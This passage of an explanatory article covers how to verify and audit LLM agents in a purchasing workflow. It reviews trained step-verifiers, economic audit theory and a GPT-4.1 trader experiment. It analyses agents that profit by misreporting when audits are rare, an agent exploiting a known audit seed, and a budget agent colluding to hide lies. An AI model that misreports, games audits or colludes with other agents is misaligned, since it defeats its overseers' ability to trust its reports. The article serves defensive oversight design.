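The trained model called for alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of steps. Both agents gained about 1.7 percentage points over no checking, or eight or nine tasks out of 500. Results varied by about a point between repeated runs, so the gain is uncertain. The reduction in computation compared with checking every step is much clearer. Sah and colleagues' customer-service agents also used at least twice as many tokens with constant checking and gained very little.

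The researchers count the small model as free in their reported costs, but it still has to read every proposed action, about 46 per task, and this version makes two calls for each. They also chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 tasks, which probably makes that result look a little better than it would on new tasks. They didn't tune the threshold separately for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its result is the fairer test.

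Training seems to have made the model better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking similar ones. On the 202 tasks, a version trained only to give scores solved 72.3 percent when it intervened at 0.5 percent of steps. When it chose among alternatives at every step, it solved 67.2 percent, slightly below the 68.5 percent the agent solved without any verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from very different candidates, but in use had to compare three similar ones from the same agent. When the small model picked the steps and MiniMax-M2.7 chose among the alternatives, they solved 73.3 percent, compared with 72.0 percent when the small model did both at the same threshold. A company could similarly have a cheap model flag doubtful orders and a stronger one decide on them.

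In an earlier trial, the researchers compared simple rules for choosing which steps to check. Checking only the closing steps covered 4 percent of steps and solved 76.6 percent of the tasks, while checking every fifth step covered 21 percent and solved 75.0 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the comparison agrees with the finding that the last steps matter most. In all four attempts at one task, the agent found the right repair and tested it successfully. In the attempts that failed, it then removed needed files while cleaning up and submitted the result without retesting. The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by editing an order after the buyer has approved it, so the budget agent should compare the outgoing order with the one she saw.

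How an agent is asked for alternatives can also affect its work. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse, it solved only about 70 percent of the tasks. The request for diversity may have caused the harm, because verification without that instruction didn't lower the results.

### What each method needs, and what it was tested on

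| | Two thresholds | Position in the workflow | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks at | A cheap score | Where the step is and how many inputs it has | The proposed action and the run so far |
| What it needs beforehand | For the fixed rule, calibrated scores and the share of wrong responses; for the online version, only targets and starting thresholds | Example workflows with a record of every step and the correct final results | Successful runs, a copy of the environment in which to try actions, and scores from a stronger model |
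| What it needs in use | An expensive check that the company can trust | A way to undo work, if later steps run ahead | A small model that reads every step |
| What the experiments checked | Mathematics answers and Sudoku moves | The outputs of steps | Commands and edits by a coding agent |

None of these experiments tested whether a justification was correct. In the mathematics experiment, the weaker judge read the reasoning, but the strong check compared the final answer with the known one, so a right answer with bad reasoning counted as right. The Sudoku agent gave a short reason for each move, but the judge never saw those reasons. Zou and colleagues told their judges to assess the action and ignore the agent's reasoning.

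The two-threshold rule is the easiest to adapt because it requires only a score and a verdict. The company can count an order as right if its claims match the records and it breaks no rules. But nobody has shown that scores that take little compute can separate true justifications from false ones well enough to save many checks. Judges tend to score confident writing higher, so false justifications may score as high as true ones.

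The position rule needs more care here because a false claim about the warranty spreads only if a later step uses it. A fault test for justifications should therefore change claims one at a time and record which changes affect the order. A trained gate would need new labels, because training a model to recognize sensible shell commands doesn't teach it to judge quotes.

A company with no records can start with the position rule and have the buyer check every order that the supplier won't take back before it goes out. For returnable orders, it can use the online thresholds, with a fairly large random sample at first. The buyer's verdicts then show how well the scores that take little compute work, and after some months there may be enough verdicts to train a gate.

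## Audits and penalties for agents that gain by misreporting

An agent that gains from a false statement may take into account how often anybody checks, whereas an agent that misreads a quote makes the same mistake regardless. Suppose again that the purchasing agent earns credit for every approved order, compliant or not. If the budget agent opens one quote in a hundred, the purchasing agent may do best to report a warranty it never obtained. The company has to choose an audit rate and a penalty that make such false reports unprofitable. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, mainly for loans, insurance, taxes and hiring.

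### What unchecked claims can convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models cheap talk between a better-informed sender and a receiver. It shows that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals its information falls in, and that the report becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out a simple version. The true number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each side loses the square of its distance from the action it wants, and the sender always wants an action higher by b. The boundaries θ between the intervals then satisfy

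θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. Suppose a department needs between 0 and 100 laptops, and the purchasing agent always wants 10 more than the department needs. The most it can credibly convey is whether the need is below or above 30. The budget agent then funds 15 laptops or 65. If the need is exactly 30, the purchasing agent wants 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The budget agent couldn't believe a more precise report such as "20", because an agent that needed 10 would send it too.

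The earlier example of the two quotes showed that an unchecked report that an order complies conveys no information if the purchasing agent wants every order approved. The agent can still be credible about which of two offers is better, provided it gains equally from both. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods whose values to the buyer are independent, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by naming the better good, and the buyer benefits too. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because even a slight preference of the seller's own could determine the message. A small bonus from supplier 207 would be enough to give the purchasing agent such a preference.

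### Paying to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a receiver who can pay to learn the truth. An investor funds a firm, and only the firm sees its profit unless somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the firm would report whichever profit made its payment to the investor smallest, so the payment has to be a fixed amount. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when profit is too low to cover that amount, much as a lender examines a borrower's books in a bankruptcy.

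The laptop company could similarly give its purchasing agent $1,150 per laptop without checking, and check every request for more. The agent could then get extra money only if the company checked its request.

The company doesn't need to check every such request. Townsend showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. If an audit is guaranteed, lying is clearly worse for the agent than honesty, so the company can lower the audit probability until the agent is almost indifferent between the two, and save the cost of the audits it skips. Heavier penalties allow fewer audits. If penalties can be unlimited, the audit probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it can't be zero, because then a lying agent would never be penalized.

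Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, extended the case for random audits to taxes and insurance under very general conditions. They also found that the tax authority should reward people whose reports an audit confirms. The reward gives an agent something to lose by lying, which is useful if the auditor can't impose a large penalty.

### Checking part of a statement

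An agent can sometimes tell small lies but not large ones. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled this by letting the messages an agent can send depend on the truth. They worked out when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, whatever a designer can achieve with any set of rules, it can also achieve with rules under which everyone reports honestly.

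A hypothetical example shows how the principle can fail. A company wants to approve only orders that save at least $500, but its checks catch the purchasing agent only if it exaggerates a saving by more than $100. If the company approves orders with reported savings of at least $500, an order that saves only $400 can pass. If it requires a reported $600 instead, the agent can still get an order that saves $500 approved by exaggerating, but it can report a $450 saving as at most $550. The company then makes the right decision on every order, but its file contains false savings for some approved orders, which would mislead an auditor who later relied on it.

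Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, considered a listener who can check only one of two facts and cannot punish a lie. Suppose an order complies only if its price and warranty claims are both true, and the purchasing agent always makes both claims. One order has two true claims, a second has a false warranty claim, and a third has a false price claim. If the budget agent refuses without checking, it turns away the good order. If it checks one claim, it accepts the order in which the other claim is false. However it randomizes among refusing, checking the price and checking the warranty, its chances of error on the three orders add up to at least one. With two facts, the listener never needs more randomness than a fair coin to minimize error.

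If a share δ of orders complies, refusing every order gives an overall error rate of δ, while checking one claim at random gives at most (1 − δ)/2. The better of these two policies therefore never has an error rate above 1/3. An error rate near one third would be unacceptable for purchasing, which is a good reason to add penalties or check more than one claim.

A listener sometimes does better by letting the speaker choose the evidence. Suppose two scores are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a request deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one score makes a mistake a quarter of the time. If the speaker instead has to show one score of at least 2/3 to get approval, the listener makes a mistake only a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. *Information transmission in persuasion models*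 (2024) describes a similar arrangement in which an employer gains by letting a job applicant choose among several evaluation tracks.

### Explanatory Equilibrium

Bańka and Chudziak apply these ideas to agents built on LLMs. They call it an Explanatory Equilibrium when agents keep exchanging partly checkable reasons even though giving and checking those reasons both use resources.

The proposer sends an action with a reasoning artifact

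r = (c, t),

where c is a set of typed claims and t is a short text. In their experiment, a trader makes four claims to a risk manager. It declares whether it is hedging or speculating, whether the risk is within the limit, whether the net delta is within bounds, and how confident it is. (Delta measures how much a position's value moves with the price of the asset behind it.)

The validator audits an artifact with probability q. In an audit, it checks B randomly chosen claims, then accepts the proposal if the audit passes and rejects it otherwise. Without an audit, it decides from the typed claims alone. The expected work of checking is proportional to qB, so checking four claims in a tenth of cases takes as much work as checking two in a fifth.

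The validator also rejects ambiguous proposals that come without checkable claims, unless their reported figures are comfortably within the limits. Bańka and Chudziak call the good proposals lost this way the "cost of silence."

If compliance is easy to prove, most proposers with compliant orders will prove it, so an order without proof is more likely to be bad. Whether to reject all orders without proof depends on the losses from each kind of mistake. At the earlier figures of $60 for accepting a bad order and $15 for refusing a good one, rejecting them all costs less than accepting them all once more than 20 percent are bad.

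### When misreporting stops paying

Consider a proposer whose action breaks a rule. It gains V if the validator accepts the action anyway and loses L if an audit exposes the false artifact. Let p be the probability of exposure, which combines the chance of an audit with the chance that the audit finds the lie. Writing a false artifact costs Cₘ and writing an honest one costs Cₕ. The expected payoff from misreporting is

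(1 − p)V − pL − Cₘ.

An honest artifact leads to rejection, so it pays −Cₕ. Misreporting doesn't pay if

−Cₕ ≥ (1 − p)V − pL − Cₘ.

Collecting the terms in p gives

−Cₕ ≥ V − p(V + L) − Cₘ,

and therefore

p(V + L) ≥ V + Cₕ − Cₘ.

The published condition has the two costs the other way round, with V + Cₘ − Cₕ on the right. That appears to be a slip, since it would make a lie harder to deter the more it cost to write. It makes no difference if the two artifacts cost about the same. In that case the condition becomes

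p ≥ V / (V + L).

To make lying unprofitable, the validator has to expose half of all lies if the penalty equals the gain from an undetected lie, but only one in ten if the penalty is nine times that gain.

### The trader and the risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak used GPT-4.1 for both agents. They ran each configuration for 200 episodes with each of five random seeds. About half the episodes were ambiguous: the trader was hedging, and its position was inside the limits by no more than 8 percent. The trader submitted either an artifact or only its action. In the main runs, V was 1, L was 2, and an audit checked all four claims.

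With artifacts, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of ambiguous proposals at every audit rate. Without them, the approval rate fell from about 9 percent with no audits to zero when the risk manager audited everything. The share of approved proposals that broke a limit stayed below 1 percent. The texts averaged 17 or 18 words.

For the ambiguous episodes, the researchers also measured welfare, which is the sum of both agents' payoffs after deductions for text, audits and penalties.

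| Audit rate q | Welfare with artifacts | Welfare without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

In these episodes, the gap between welfare with and without artifacts grew with the audit rate because audits reduced welfare more when there were no artifacts. Moving from no audits to constant audits lowered welfare by 0.31 without artifacts and slightly, by 0.10, with them. Welfare with artifacts was highest at audit rates of 0 and 0.1, so the growing gap does not show that audits make artifacts more valuable.

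The large gap between the two columns follows mostly from the setup. Every ambiguous proposal was compliant by design, so a risk manager that accepted all of them would have made no mistakes, but the decision rule required it to reject those without claims. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 can fill in the claims well enough to satisfy such a rule. Because the ambiguous episodes included no bad proposals, the results don't show whether the claims help a validator separate good borderline proposals from bad ones.

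The comparison also can't show that the structure of the claims mattered. No trader sent the same information in ordinary prose, so the extra information alone may have made the difference. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge this limitation.

### Whether audits kept the trader honest

Two further sets of runs tested what happens when lying pays more and when audits check less. Both used an audit rate of 0.3. For the changes in incentives, the condition above gives the exposure probability that deterrence requires:

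| Incentives | Required p | Highest possible p | Failed audits (%) | Bad approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1, L = 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.2 |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.4 |
| V = 1, L = 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 17 | 0.0 |

Only an audit can expose a lie, so p can't exceed q. Only the last row can satisfy the condition. In the middle row, a trader that maximised its expected payoff would have lied whenever its position broke a limit, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 per lie. Yet only 0.4 percent of approvals were bad.

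The condition is even harder to meet when an audit checks fewer claims. If one of the trader's four claims is false, an audit of B randomly chosen claims finds it with probability B/4.

| Claims checked | Chance of exposing one false claim | Penalty needed | Failed audits (%) | Bad approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 12.3V | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 5.7V | 22 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.3V | 26 | 1.0 |

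Bańka and Chudziak infer from the low rate of bad approvals that the prospect of a single random check is enough to keep agents honest about the whole artifact. Under their own model, that would require a penalty of more than 12 times the gain. The highest ratio of penalty to gain in their experiments was 4, and that was in the other set of runs.

Another reason for doubt is that none of the 300 audits of a single random claim failed, although 26 percent of full audits found at least one bad claim. Single-claim audits should fail at least a quarter as often as full ones, which is about 6.5 percent of the time, or about 20 failures in 300 audits. One possible reason is that some tests compare one claim with another, which an audit of one claim can't do. The trader may also have behaved differently, though a weaker audit should deter misreporting less.

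A failed audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the trader lied. Audits were random, so in the V = 1, L = 2 runs about 20 percent of the unaudited proposals would probably have failed an audit too. If those proposals had all broken the limits and the risk manager had accepted them, about 15 percent of its approvals would have been bad, but only 0.2 percent were. So either the risk manager rejected most of them because of what the trader admitted in its claims, or proposals often failed audits for reasons other than a broken limit.

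The run with no audits is the strongest evidence against deterrence. The trader faced no risk of exposure, so no penalty could have deterred it, yet bad approvals stayed below 1 percent. Bańka and Chudziak write that deception did increase without audits when V was 2 and L was 1, but they give no figures for that case, which would best show whether audits matter.

Something other than the modelled penalty therefore probably kept misreporting low. GPT-4.1's training may make it reluctant to state falsehoods even when a prompt rewards them. Economists would model this as a cost of lying, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such models between cheap talk and models in which agents can withhold information but not lie. If a lie costs the agent k regardless of whether anybody finds out, the condition becomes

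p(V + L) + k ≥ V.

With no audits and V = 1, a k of 1 would be enough. Alternatively, the trader may not have calculated expected payoffs, or the prompt may have made honest reporting the easy option. These explanations matter for a company because they may not hold for another model, or for the same model after training that rewards approvals.

Bańka and Chudziak are more cautious in their broader interpretation than in their remarks on spot checks. They present the model as stylised, do not claim a full equilibrium analysis, and attribute the stability to the acceptance rules as well as the audits. They conclude that the main effect came from having partly checkable claims at all, and that there was no sharp threshold in the audit rate. The results fit that conclusion better than the idea that audits deter misreporting. The limitations they state include one-off interactions, error-free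 audits, a simple set of claims, and a single model with fixed prompts.

### Setting the audit rate, the budget and the penalty

The condition is still useful for planning, because a designer can't count on an agent's reluctance to lie. Suppose an approval is worth $10 to the purchasing agent, and an exposed lie costs it $40. The budget agent then has to expose 10/50, or 20 percent, of lies. If one of an order's six claims is false, and the budget agent checks B claims on a fraction q of orders, the chance of exposure is qB/6. It can reach 20 percent by checking all six claims on 20 percent of orders or three claims on 40 percent. Checking one claim on every order isn't enough, since that exposes only about 17 percent of lies.

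Both workable options have qB = 1.2. If the work of checking is proportional to qB, they take the same amount of work, so a smaller audit budget saves nothing against a single false claim. If each audit also takes a fixed amount of work, such as the buyer opening the files, doing fewer audits and checking everything in each takes less work overall.

Spot checks are more efficient when a lie requires several false claims. If a false price also requires a false total, an audit of three of the six claims finds at least one of the two false ones 80 percent of the time. The company can then audit 25 percent of orders instead of 40 percent. It can make lies require more false claims by asking for overlapping facts, such as the unit price, the total and the supplier's reference number.

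The audit rate matters only for claims that need a phone call or a person's time, because a program can check the others on every order at almost no cost. If only the warranty claim needs such a check, and checking it costs the buyer $6, auditing 20 percent of orders costs an average of $1.20 per order. Raising the penalty from $40 to $90 halves the required audit rate to 10 percent and the average cost to $0.60 per order.

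The checking rate can also differ between claims. If a lie about the warranty is worth $10 and a lie about delivery is worth $2, a $40 penalty requires checking the warranty on 20 percent of orders but delivery on only about 5 percent. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that institutions could give priority to one core claim. But if the agent knows that nobody checks the other claims, it can lie about those. The agent also must not be able to predict which orders will be randomly selected for checking. Their simulation used fixed seeds so that others could reproduce it, but a purchasing agent that learned the seed would know which orders would not be checked.

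It's less clear how a penalty affects an LLM. A fine affects the company that operates the agent, and a lower reward affects the model during training, but telling the model in a prompt that it will lose 40 points may or may not change what it writes. In the trader experiment, raising the penalty from 2 to 4 reduced failed audits only from 20 to 17 percent. Designers should test different penalties on cases with known answers, and rely on penalties only if false claims become rarer as the penalty rises.

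Reducing the gain from misreporting, V, is often better. The company could give the purchasing agent credit only for orders that turn out to comply, or give it the same credit whether the budget agent approves or refuses. The second option reduces V to zero, so the company needs audits only to catch mistakes.

The principal can also grant less than the agent asks for. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides a good among several agents but can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with allocations that depart from the ideal ones to keep agents honest. A crude version would fund 35 laptops when an unaudited department asks for 40. With limited capacity, the audit rate falls as requests increase. A buyer who can audit 20 orders a day covers 20 percent of 100 orders but only 5 percent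 of 400.

### Making sure the audits happen

Audits can deter misreporting so well that they are no longer worth their cost. Suppose an audit costs $6 and catching a bad order saves $60. Auditing then saves money only if more than 10 percent of orders are bad. If the threat of audits makes nearly all orders compliant, a budget agent that minimises its costs will stop auditing, and lying becomes profitable again. In theory, the share of bad orders settles at about 10 percent, where the budget agent has no preference between auditing and not auditing because both cost it the same.

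Glazer and Rubinstein's rule avoids this problem. They prove that the listener has no reason to depart from it after hearing the speaker's claims, because some speakers keep lying when there are no penalties, so checking is still worthwhile. Audits meant to deter lying need someone committed to carrying them out. Di Porto and co-authors used Italian tax data to estimate how much is lost when auditors choose their own cases instead of following a policy fixed in advance. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government can get the full benefit of commitment by delegating audit policy to a manager under a simple incentive scheme.

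This is easier to solve in software, where a separate program can draw the orders to audit at a fixed rate and the budget agent can't skip any. The program should log each draw so the company can confirm that the audits took place.

### Mistaken audits

If an audit finds a lie only 80 percent of the time, p falls by a fifth and the company has to audit more often. False alarms are a bigger problem because they punish honest agents, and heavy penalties make this worse. Suppose the company audits 30 percent of orders with a penalty of 12.3V, as the single-claim audits above would require, and 5 percent of audits of honest orders wrongly fail. An honest agent would lose its approval and pay the penalty on 1.5 percent of its orders. Its average loss per order would be 0.015 × 13.3V, or about a fifth of what an approval is worth. It may then avoid legitimate orders that look unusual. The company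 should therefore hold the order after a failed audit but impose the penalty only if a second, independent check also fails.

Some false alarms come from vague rules. Slemrod (1988) treated taxable income as partly random, because the tax code is unclear in its details and auditors' judgments vary. The tax authority can reduce that randomness. In the purchasing system, two careful auditors could disagree about whether an order has "adequate quotes", but would seldom disagree about whether it has two quotes from different suppliers dated within the last 30 days.

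### Reputation

Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a validator could lower the audit rate as an agent builds up a good record. An agent caught lying would then lose the lower rate, which acts as an additional penalty. Suppose that after catching a lie, the company checks the agent's next 100 orders, and each check causes a delay that costs the agent $2. Being caught then costs the agent $200, so if a lie gains it $10, the company needs to expose only 10/210, or about 5 percent, of lies to remove the incentive to lie.

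This works only if the agent or its operator has a stake in future orders. An LLM that retains nothing between runs may have no such stake, and a company may replace the model before its record matters. The company should probably attach the record to the operator and return to frequent audits whenever the underlying model changes.

A clean record is also weak evidence of honesty if the agent has rarely been audited. If the company audits 5 percent of orders, there is a 36 percent chance that it has audited none of an agent's first 20. An agent could also behave well on small orders so that it can cheat on a large one. If a lie is worth $500, a loss of $200 deters it only if the company exposes at least 71 percent of such lies. The audit rate therefore has to rise with the size of the order, even for agents with good records.

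### Collusion

These calculations assume that the auditor reports what it finds. If the budget agent also earns credit for approved orders, it has a reason to overlook a false warranty claim, and p can fall to zero however often it audits. The shared reward can cause this without any agreement between the agents. Bańka and Chudziak don't consider this case, but their condition extends to it.

Suppose the budget agent discovers a lie, and the two agents can share gains and losses. If it reports the lie, together they lose L. If it hides the lie, they gain V unless a second audit exposes them both, in which case they lose L plus a penalty A for the auditor. If the second audit happens with probability s and never misses, hiding the lie doesn't pay if

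s ≥ (V + L) / (V + L + A).

With V = $10, L = $40 and A = $50, the company has to repeat half of the audits. Raising L, the purchasing agent's penalty, increases that share because the agent then gains more from the auditor's silence. At L = $90, the company needs half as many first audits but has to repeat two-thirds of them. Total checking still falls with these figures, though by less than the original condition suggests. The company can reduce the problem by giving the budget agent no credit for approvals and by using programs for as many checks as possible, with records that neither agent can edit.
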